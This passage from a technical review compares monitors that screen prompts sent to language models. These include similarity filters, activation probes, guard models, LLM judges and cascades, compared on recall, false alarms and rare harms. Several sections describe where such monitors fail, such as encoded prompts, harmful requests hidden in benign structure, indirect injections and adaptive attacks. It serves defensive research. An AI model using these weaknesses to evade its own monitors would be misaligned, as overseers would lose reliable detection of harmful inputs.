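| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1% | 98.2% | 8.9% | 68.5% |

With the first encoder, the average refused nearly every query, regardless of how many terms it contained, while the classifier let through almost half of those with five terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the average is more robust because an attacker can push a query across a learned boundary but can't easily make it resemble a genuine question. Their results support this for only one of the five encoders. With the other four, the average did better in 2 of 40 comparisons, which covered both test sets and all five term counts.

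The study also doesn't report how many legitimate questions each filter refused. A filter that refused everything would score 100% in every column. The researchers chose the threshold to maximise accuracy on the 86 training questions, so the filters didn't refuse all of those. But a new legitimate question that lists several technical terms might closely resemble the altered queries. We can also infer little from the study about filters that store harmful examples, because a filter built around allowed content refuses unusual inputs by default.

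### Distances inside a language model

Two recent methods measure distances between activations instead of embeddings, and their developers report that they match or beat guard models.

#### Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, call their method MLPM. It was previously known as Latent Prototype Moderator. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of activations for every token. MLPM takes the activations at the prompt's last token and, for each layer, computes the average over harmful training prompts, $\mu_1$, and over harmless ones, $\mu_0$. It then measures how far a new prompt's activations $h$ are from each average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

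$$d(h,\mu)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the activations vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives less weight to differences in directions where prompts vary a lot. MLPM converts the two distances into a probability of harm at each layer and combines the layers with learned weights, many of which are zero.

MLPM is much closer to a classifier than its name suggests. It uses the same $\Sigma$ for both averages, so a prompt is equally far from them when

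$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(h-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)=0.$$

This equation describes a flat boundary, like the one logistic regression learns. At each layer, the method is a linear classifier whose weights come from averages and a matrix rather than gradual training. It stores no individual examples, so a single harmful prompt of a rare kind barely changes the average.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight datasets. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

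| Monitor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| MLPM on Llama-8B | 88.3 |
| MLPM on Mistral-7B | 87.6 |
| MLPM on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |

MLPM beat the best guard model, WildGuard, with one of its four base models and came within three points of it with the other three. That is impressive for a method that adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to read the prompt. WildGuard is the fairest comparison because it comes from the same project as MLPM's training data. The other guard models were trained on different data and definitions of harm. All the guard models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how MLPM compares with newer ones.

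F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test, so it is a poor guide to performance on live traffic. According to the paper, MLPM's false-positive rate is about 1% on ordinary harmless prompts, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms in the running example.

The developers also connected MLPM to the models it reads and had the system refuse every prompt it flagged. With Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78% to 16%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. With OLMo2, which already refused more, harmful answers fell only from 21% to 15%. A monitor can evidently reduce harmful answers much more in a permissive model than in a cautious one, even when its recall is similar on both.

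#### kNNGuard

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, keep individual examples. Their reference set has only 50 allowed prompts and 50 forbidden ones. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out how it works:

1. The operator runs the 100 examples through an ordinary language model, each after an instruction that describes what to allow and reject. The software stores the last token's activations from nine layers.
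2. When a prompt arrives, the software finds its 13 nearest examples at each layer by cosine distance.
3. Those examples vote, and closer ones count for more.
4. The software averages the layers' results, giving more weight to the layers that best separate the two groups of examples.
5. A small encoder embeds the prompt, and the software holds a second vote among the nearest embeddings. It then uses whichever result is further from 0.5, or a blend if they are about equally decisive.

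If $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a forbidden example and 0 for an allowed one, the result of one vote is

$$s=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}.$$

This vote makes it hard for a single forbidden example to decide the outcome. Suppose a rare kind of harmful prompt has only one similar forbidden example, at a distance of 0.5, and its other 12 neighbours are allowed prompts at 0.7. The forbidden example has a weight of 2 and the others have a combined weight of 17, so the score is 0.10. To reach a score of 0.5, the forbidden example would have to be a near copy of the prompt, at a distance below 0.06. At a distance of 0.5, the operator would need six such examples among the 13 neighbours. The basic similarity rule ignores the other 12 neighbours.

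Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by the company that developed the method with Lancaster University, gives these averages:

| Monitor | F1 | False-positive rate plus miss rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

These rows cover different tests, and Mindgard warns that they are "not fully comparable". Mindgard tested kNNGuard in six areas. Three concerned whether a prompt or output was on topic, and F1 in those areas was 95% to 99%. If 87.4% is a simple average, F1 in the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was only about 77%. That is slightly below the 79.2% of Safety Guard V2, which Mindgard scored only on areas relevant to safety. The results are therefore clearer evidence that kNNGuard is fast and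 can keep a chatbot on topic than that it has an advantage in detecting harm.

### Does the representation matter more than the rule?

On the same activations, distance-based methods and trained classifiers differ by a few points, and neither is consistently better. MLPM, which is distance-based, had an average F1 of 88.0 across four base models, while two types of trained classifier from earlier papers, including Ayub and Majumdar's, scored 84.0 and 85.1. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the reverse. Logistic regression on one layer of Llama was 81.8% accurate on datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 76.0% for a Mahalanobis method on the same layer.

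The two results may differ because Fomin's distance method used only one layer and was tested on many indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or email that the model reads. Logistic regression beat it by 31 and 37 points on two datasets of this type, but the distance method was competitive on more direct attacks and raised fewer false alarms on ordinary emails.

How a method measures distance can matter more than whether it uses distance at all. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance, and a single layer with several. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the four base models.

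| | Last layer only | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.3 | 88.0 |

That advantage may not hold for other features. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that measures distance from safe prompts, using features that a second network extracts from the activations. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than two simpler distances on all but one of the models with at least eight billion parameters.

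Changing the representation can have a far larger effect. Ronchetti used kNNGuard's voting rule to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage, which tests for factual errors, not harm. On short inputs, voting among embeddings had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance, while voting among activations reached 0.99. An encoder mostly captures a text's topic, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

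Some harmful prompts pose a similar problem. A question about how a poison works and a request for help using one share a topic but differ in what the user wants. A language model has to represent that difference to respond, so its activations may contain information that an embedding loses. In kNNGuard, the model also reads the operator's policy before the prompt, so its activations can reflect whether the prompt breaks that policy, whereas an encoder gives a prompt the same embedding under every policy.

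The quality of the activations depends on how developers trained the model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran MLPM on successive versions of OLMo2 saved during its training. Average F1 rose from 54% to 72% early in general training, but by only six more points during the rest of it. It rose about ten more points when the developers trained the model to follow instructions. MLPM also worked on models without instruction training, but mostly on prompts similar to its own training data.

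#### When activations do worse

Activations don't always work better than embeddings. On Aegis 2.0, the varied collection of unsafe content from the codebook study, Ronchetti found that the AUC of kNNGuard's activation votes, averaged over two models, fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554, close to chance, on prompts of more than 1,000. Embedding votes had an AUC of about 0.78 on the same long prompts.

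The stored examples were all short, and activations shift as a prompt gets longer, so a long prompt lands in a different region from all of them. The encoder avoided this by reading only the first 256 tokens, which was enough because the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. It would miss a harmful request that appeared only later. When Ronchetti added a second reference set of longer examples, the combined AUC on long prompts rose from 0.721 to 0.886. The mismatch between the reference set and the inputs mattered more here than the rule or the representation.

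The model's own refusals are a simpler alternative to any method that reads activations. In one comparison, mentioned in the second section, monitors of this type had no advantage over refusals at a matched false-alarm rate.

### Kinds of harm missing from the training data

Fomin's main result is that ordinary tests greatly overstate how well probes generalise. Developers usually pool several datasets and split the prompts at random, so training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin instead trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The benchmark had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

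For logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 under the usual method to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 8 to 16.5 points. One reason may be that the probes partly recognise datasets instead of attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset was enough to get the label right.

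The probe's recall varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. It detected 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both datasets contain direct requests for harmful content. In InjecAgent, where instructions are hidden in the output of software tools, a probe on Llama's activations detected 99% of them, while a probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

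Fomin then left whole categories of attack out of training. Without AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifier's recall on their prompts fell from 71% to 45%. This is the most direct evidence here of what a classifier catches when it has not been trained on any examples of a kind of harm. The filter in the codebook study caught only 3% to 6% of the prompts in its most varied benchmark, but it was tested on different prompts, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and had far fewer training examples. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from using a classifier.

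Galinkin and Sablotny found an even larger drop. Their random forest caught 96% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, which shares a source with its training data, but only 19% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. PromptGuard, a small fine-tuned detector from Meta, caught 81% on ToxicChat with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, but it flagged half of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a retrained classifier likewise caught only about a tenth of two kinds of automated attack that were missing from its training data.

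A classifier can catch a new kind of harmful input if that input shares features with known harm, even when it doesn't resemble any single example. This probably gives classifiers an advantage over similarity filters on new kinds of harm, but these results suggest that operators can't rely on it.

### Guard models and judges

Fomin compared the probe with two of Meta's guard models and with Llama-3.1-8B used as a judge. The table shows recall by type of attack, with the probe at its stricter threshold.

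| Type of attack | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Every system in the table did poorly on at least one type of attack. Llama Guard caught nearly all direct requests, which its developers trained it to recognise, but missed most other attacks. PromptGuard 2 caught every attempt to extract the password and had the fewest false positives, but it missed more than half of the other attacks. A monitor's average recall therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes.

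Fomin kept the test dataset out of the probe's training data but couldn't control what Meta had used to train the guard models. The false-positive rates also differ, and PromptGuard 2 might catch more if its operator accepted as many false alarms as the others produced.

The judge's results depended on its prompt. Across four versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 19%. The version with the highest recall, which told the model to act as a security analyst, flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best practical version caught 46% of the injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at 3.4%. This judge was a small model from 2024, so a current large model would probably do much better, at a higher cost.

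These results are hard to compare with those for the classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard its own models, such as the ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. As Fomin notes, the developers optimise those classifiers against determined attackers, while the comparison above used fixed sets of prompts.

### Updates, attacks and explanations

Similarity filters are faster to update than guard models, but the published comparisons exaggerate the gap. Mindgard reports that building kNNGuard's reference set of 100 examples took 8 seconds, while fine-tuning the same base model took nearly seven hours. But the fine-tuning used 13,854 prompts. Processing all of them for kNNGuard took about seven minutes, which is 61 times as fast as fine-tuning rather than 3,000 times.

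Small classifiers are also quick to retrain, since the encoder or language model stays the same. Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes to train on about 100,000 prompts, and MLPM can compute its averages on an ordinary processor. The main delay is collecting labels. MLPM was competitive with about 1,000 training examples, whereas a similarity filter can use a single example to flag new inputs that are close to it.

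Both types of monitor can fail almost completely against an attack that disguises a prompt's text. When Ahmed and colleagues encoded 100 harmful prompts as strings of letters and numbers, their best classifier caught 7% of them, but it caught all of them when software decoded the text first. Decoding would help a similarity filter just as much, because it happens before the embedding.

The same classifier caught none of 60 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. The paper reports that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts, but this contradicts its other figures. It lists most of the 60 prompts as scoring between 0.019 and 0.023, too low to be flagged even at 0.03. The classifier's precision also implies that it already flagged about 5% of harmless prompts at 0.25. An operator would need to test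 the 0.03 threshold before using it.

These attacks were fixed, and an attacker who can adapt to a monitor should do better. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues that used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. None of the comparisons in this section tested a basic similarity filter and a classifier against the same adaptive attack, so they don't show which is harder to evade.

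Of the alternatives, kNNGuard comes closest to a similarity filter in how easily its flags can be traced, because it can list the neighbours that voted. However, 13 neighbours at nine layers are harder to interpret than one match. MLPM and logistic regression do not provide a matching example.

Fomin tried to explain probes' decisions by splitting activations into features that each seem to represent one concept, then listing the features that contributed most to a score. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the Llama probe, 14 owed much of their influence to particular datasets. A reviewer who relied on those 14 might learn only that a prompt was formatted like the attacks in one dataset, not whether it was harmful. Reducing the weight of such features changed the top 20 features for 98% of the prompts tested, but Fomin has not yet tested whether people find the new explanations more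 useful.

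## How can similarity filters and classifiers be combined?

An operator who runs both a similarity filter and a classifier has to decide what happens when their results differ. Under an "either" rule, the system flags an input if at least one of them does. With gating, the classifier runs only on inputs that resemble a stored example and makes the final decision. Meta's pipeline uses gating when it passes matches to another classifier. The operator can also run the classifier on every input and give it the nearest stored examples as evidence.

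### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose the filter has a recall of $r_1=0.6$, the classifier has a recall of $r_2=0.8$, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule misses a harmful input only when both detectors miss it, so its recall is

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)=1-0.4\times0.2=0.92.$$

Gating flags an input only when both detectors flag it, so its recall is $r_1r_2=0.48$. The same formulas give the false-positive rates. The last two columns show the results for the running example of 10 million inputs, 100 of them harmful.

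| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 60% | 1% | 60 | 100,000 |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 1% | 80 | 100,000 |
| Either | 92% | 1.99% | 92 | 199,000 |
| Gating | 48% | 0.01% | 48 | 1,000 |

With gating, about 1 flag in 22 is correct, compared with 1 in 2,200 under the "either" rule.

An operator who uses gating can set a lower similarity threshold, because a false match only triggers one run of the classifier. If a lower threshold raised the filter's recall to 90% and sent 10% of harmless inputs to the classifier, the system would have a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But lowering the threshold works only if the missed inputs score just below it. On the most varied benchmark in the codebook study, even a perfect classifier behind a gate with a threshold of about 0.66 would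 miss 71% of the harmful English prompts.

### Misses that both detectors share

Let $m$ be the share of harmful inputs that both detectors miss, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the detectors' individual recalls. The "either" rule then has a recall of $1-m$, and gating has $r_1+r_2-1+m$, which is $0.4+m$ here. If the detectors' misses are independent, $m$ is 0.08, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

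Rare kinds of harmful input raise $m$, because a kind that is missing from the reference set is probably missing from the classifier's training data too. The two often come from the same reviewers and user reports. The next table uses invented numbers in which a quarter of the harmful inputs are of rare kinds and the two detectors still have overall recalls of 60% and 80%.

| | Common kinds | Rare kinds | All harmful inputs |
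|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| Classifier | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Either | 99% | 45% | 85% |
| Gating | 71% | 5% | 55% |

Within each kind of input, the two detectors' misses are independent. The "either" rule still catches only 85% overall, rather than the 92% expected if misses were independent across all inputs, because rare inputs are hard for both detectors. Gating catches more overall than the 48% in the first table, which could reassure an operator even though the system catches only one rare input in 20.

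Shared false alarms mostly harm gating. *Agentic Security*, a 2026 review of language-model tools for testing computer security, uses a parameter ρ for how often the second stage simply repeats the first stage's errors. With ρ at 0.1, the false-positive rate in the example becomes

$$0.01\times(0.1+0.9\times0.01)=0.109\%,$$

and the system flags about 10,900 harmless inputs instead of 1,000. The review warns that two prompts to the same model are just "one detector with extra latency".

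#### Two tests at TikTok

A similarity filter and a classifier can also miss almost entirely different inputs. Liang and colleagues had people check videos from three new unwanted trends on TikTok. The similarity filter caught 478 of the 486 videos, while the existing classifier caught 7. Flagging videos caught by either detector would therefore have caught at least 478, while gating with the classifier as the final check would have caught at most 7. An operator who uses gating should let matches to new entries bypass the classifier until it has been retrained.

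The filter did so well because the operator had already stored examples of each trend. In the offline tests, the stored examples were 5% of a trend's videos, or between 10 and 1,000. An operator would have far fewer examples of a rare kind of harm.

*Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another TikTok system, which runs a classifier and a similarity search in parallel on 20-second clips. The classifier looks for known violations, such as a film or sports event on an unofficial stream, and the search compares each clip with past violations. The classifier had a recall of 67% and the search 76% when thresholds were set so that 80% of flags were correct.

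If the similarity search and the classifier missed content independently, the search would add 37% to what the classifier caught. The paper reports about 22% additional coverage. The gap suggests that the two detectors tend to miss the same content, although the paper doesn't define the 22% figure and the two recalls come from separate tests. In a live experiment, the classifier alone cut views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and adding the search cut them by a further 2% to 4%. Much of this content was copyrighted or duplicated, so the result is weak evidence about rare harms.

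### What a cheap first stage loses

A cascade uses a detector that needs little compute to decide which inputs a more compute-intensive detector will examine, so the second detector cannot catch any harmful input that the first one clears.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published example to a gated similarity filter. Its cascade, used at TikTok, compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples and discards 97.5% of videos. A large model that reads both images and text judges the rest. The cascade needs 1.5% of the computation required to run the large model on every video. Across 12 kinds of violation, it increased moderation actions by 41% on average. The paper gives no figure for the recall lost at the filter.

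However, Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from those that had passed the first stage, so the accuracy figures leave out every harmful video it discarded. They acknowledge a risk of missed detections. In the running example, such a first stage would discard 9.75 million inputs. If 40 of them were harmful, only one discarded input in 244,000 would be a mistake, but the system would miss 40% of the harmful inputs. A small random sample of the discarded inputs would probably contain none of the 40, so planted examples are again the better test.

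Yew and colleagues measured the loss at the first stage of their similarity search, where an index retrieves the nearest past clips. A second model then compares each of them with the new clip in more detail. With a shortlist of 5 clips, the index found no true match for 9.5% of the clips that had one. With a shortlist of 100, the loss fell to 1.0%, but the second model had 20 times as many pairs to compare. Cutting the embeddings from 768 numbers to 128 increased the loss by only about 0.2 percentage points at either shortlist length. This is a rare test of compression in a moderation system, but the developers had trained the encoder to work at several sizes, and the averages could hide losses on rare kinds of clip.

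#### Cascades that start with a classifier

Other cascades start with a small classifier instead of a similarity filter. *CT0* (2026) tested one on jailbreaks, sending only the inputs with middling scores to a language model. The cascade caught 94.4% of the harmful requests. The language model alone caught 96.7% of a smaller sample at about the same false-positive rate, so adding the classifier seems to have lowered recall by about two percentage points. Both false-positive rates were about 15%, which would mean 1.5 million false alarms in the running example.

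A cascade can also miss fewer harmful prompts than its most compute-intensive stage does alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and calls the language model only for scores in between. It used the language model for less than 10% of prompts and missed fewer harmful ones than the language model did alone, though the error bars were wide.

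The upper threshold lets the probe flag prompts that the language model would have cleared. For the cascade to miss fewer prompts overall, the probe must have caught more this way than it lost by clearing prompts too early. A similarity filter could use the same design by flagging near-exact copies immediately and sending looser matches to a classifier. Inputs that resemble nothing in the reference set would still fall below the lower threshold, so this design would do little for rare harmful inputs unless the filter also sent some inputs below that threshold to the classifier.

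In the cascade from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. The final score for those inputs is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so neither stage decides alone. On test attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. For an earlier two-stage version, the developers set the first threshold to flag the "vast majority" of their test attacks, so the exact share it missed is unknown.

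The same paper notes that OpenAI uses a first stage that only checks whether content is about biology. Embeddings capture topics well, so a similarity filter may be better at identifying topics than at deciding whether a request is harmful. But the operator would have to choose the dangerous topics in advance, and a new kind of harm could fall outside all of them.

General guarantees for cascades may not help with rare inputs. The guarantee for *CascadeFilter* (2026), a method for filtering database records, doesn't cover recall or performance on the minority class, which in a safety filter is the harmful inputs.

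### Retrieved examples as evidence

When the classifier judges every input, a failed search is less serious, because the classifier can still use what it learned in training to recognise the harm. Meta's Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues described in 2024, was an early system of this kind. It retrieves safe and unsafe examples, each with a short explanation, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters judges the prompt.

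Retrieval made no difference on familiar, unaltered prompts, where average precision was perfect with or without it. When those prompts were combined with deliberately garbled versions, retrieval raised average precision from 0.908 to 0.938. On the unfamiliar image-generation prompts mentioned earlier, retrieving from the original reference set raised average precision only from 0.165 to 0.229, and the large gain came when the researchers added relevant examples. Retrieval evidently helps much more when the reference set contains examples similar to the input, which it seldom does for rare inputs.

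Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the reference set and removed the explanations. When they did, the model changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator can therefore make the system block something new by adding unsafe examples, but may struggle to stop a wrongful block by adding safe ones. Chen and colleagues break down their results by how the prompts were garbled, not by kind of harm.

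#### Letting past cases vote

A newer system puts the language model before the search instead of after it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns a post into structured text that includes its topic, its main claim and the most suspicious passages, word for word.
2. An encoder embeds this text, and an approximate search finds the 16 nearest past cases.
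3. Each case votes for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

A single stored case of a rare kind can determine the result if no other stored case is close enough to count. Posts unlike any stored case go to a reviewer instead of being allowed automatically, which is an advantage for rare inputs. But unusual harmless posts also go to the reviewer, so the review workload depends on how well the stored safe cases cover ordinary traffic.

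The main test of CaseLaw used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four risk levels, with 40,000 of them available as stored cases. The researchers then changed the policy, which gave a fifth of the posts new labels, and updated the stored cases to match without retraining any model.

| System | Average recall before | Average recall after | High-risk recall before | High-risk recall after |
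|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% | 90.1% | 83.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% | 76.2% | 66.2% |

Recall here is the share of posts at each level that got exactly the right label, so a high-risk post labelled medium-risk counts as a miss. The new policy added exemptions, which may explain part of Class-RAG's drop if its model again gave too little weight to safe examples.

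Much of CaseLaw's accuracy seems to come from the first step. In a test with only safe and unsafe labels, recall on unsafe posts was 64.6% when the system embedded the original text, 72.5% when it embedded a summary, and 85.2% when it embedded the structured version.

Lu and colleagues also report results by category on a public set of prompts. CaseLaw's recall was 92% for sexual content and for violence, 90% for hate and 87% for shocking content, and it beat Class-RAG on all four. Each category had 1,000 test prompts, so none was rare. Lu and colleagues advise operators to keep the number of cases per label balanced and to avoid near-identical cases, because together these can outvote a better match.

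*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes a system that adds a similarity-weighted vote among retrieved memes only when the meme being classified comes from outside the training domain, where a trained classifier is likely to be least reliable.

### Searching past traffic

Once a reviewer confirms that an input is harmful, the operator can search for similar ones by comparing its embedding with the stored embeddings of earlier inputs. This can find harmful inputs that both the filter and the classifier missed. The operator can then add these to the filter's reference set and the classifier's training data.

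Exact search is often practical because nobody is waiting for the result. At the earlier estimate of nine seconds per 100 million embeddings, searching a billion past inputs would take about 90 seconds on one thread. The embeddings would fill about 4.1 TB. *Similarity Detection in Online Integrity*, a FOSDEM talk announcement about Meta's methods, puts the company's catalogue in the trillions. Searching one trillion embeddings this way would take about 25 hours on one thread, so a catalogue of that size would need many machines or an approximate index.

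People should check the matches before the operator acts on them, because some may be harmless. For example, a search for inputs similar to the violent group's second poster would also return the concert poster.

In offline tests, Liang and colleagues retrieved the 200 videos nearest to each example, and with their best encoder about 84% of these were correct. But every trend had at least 200 videos, and harmless videos outnumbered harmful ones by at most 50 to 1. If a rare kind of harmful video had only 12 more examples, at least 188 of the 200 results would be wrong. A reviewer would do better to start with the closest match and stop after a long run of harmless results.

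TikTok also uses past traffic to test an example before adding it to the live filter. The system accepts the example if a high enough share of its past matches were harmful. This is hard for rare kinds of harmful input, which have few past matches. If an example had only two past matches and both were harmful, its true precision could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. Moderators can add such examples by hand, and the operator can send each example's first matches to a reviewer until there are enough to judge the threshold.
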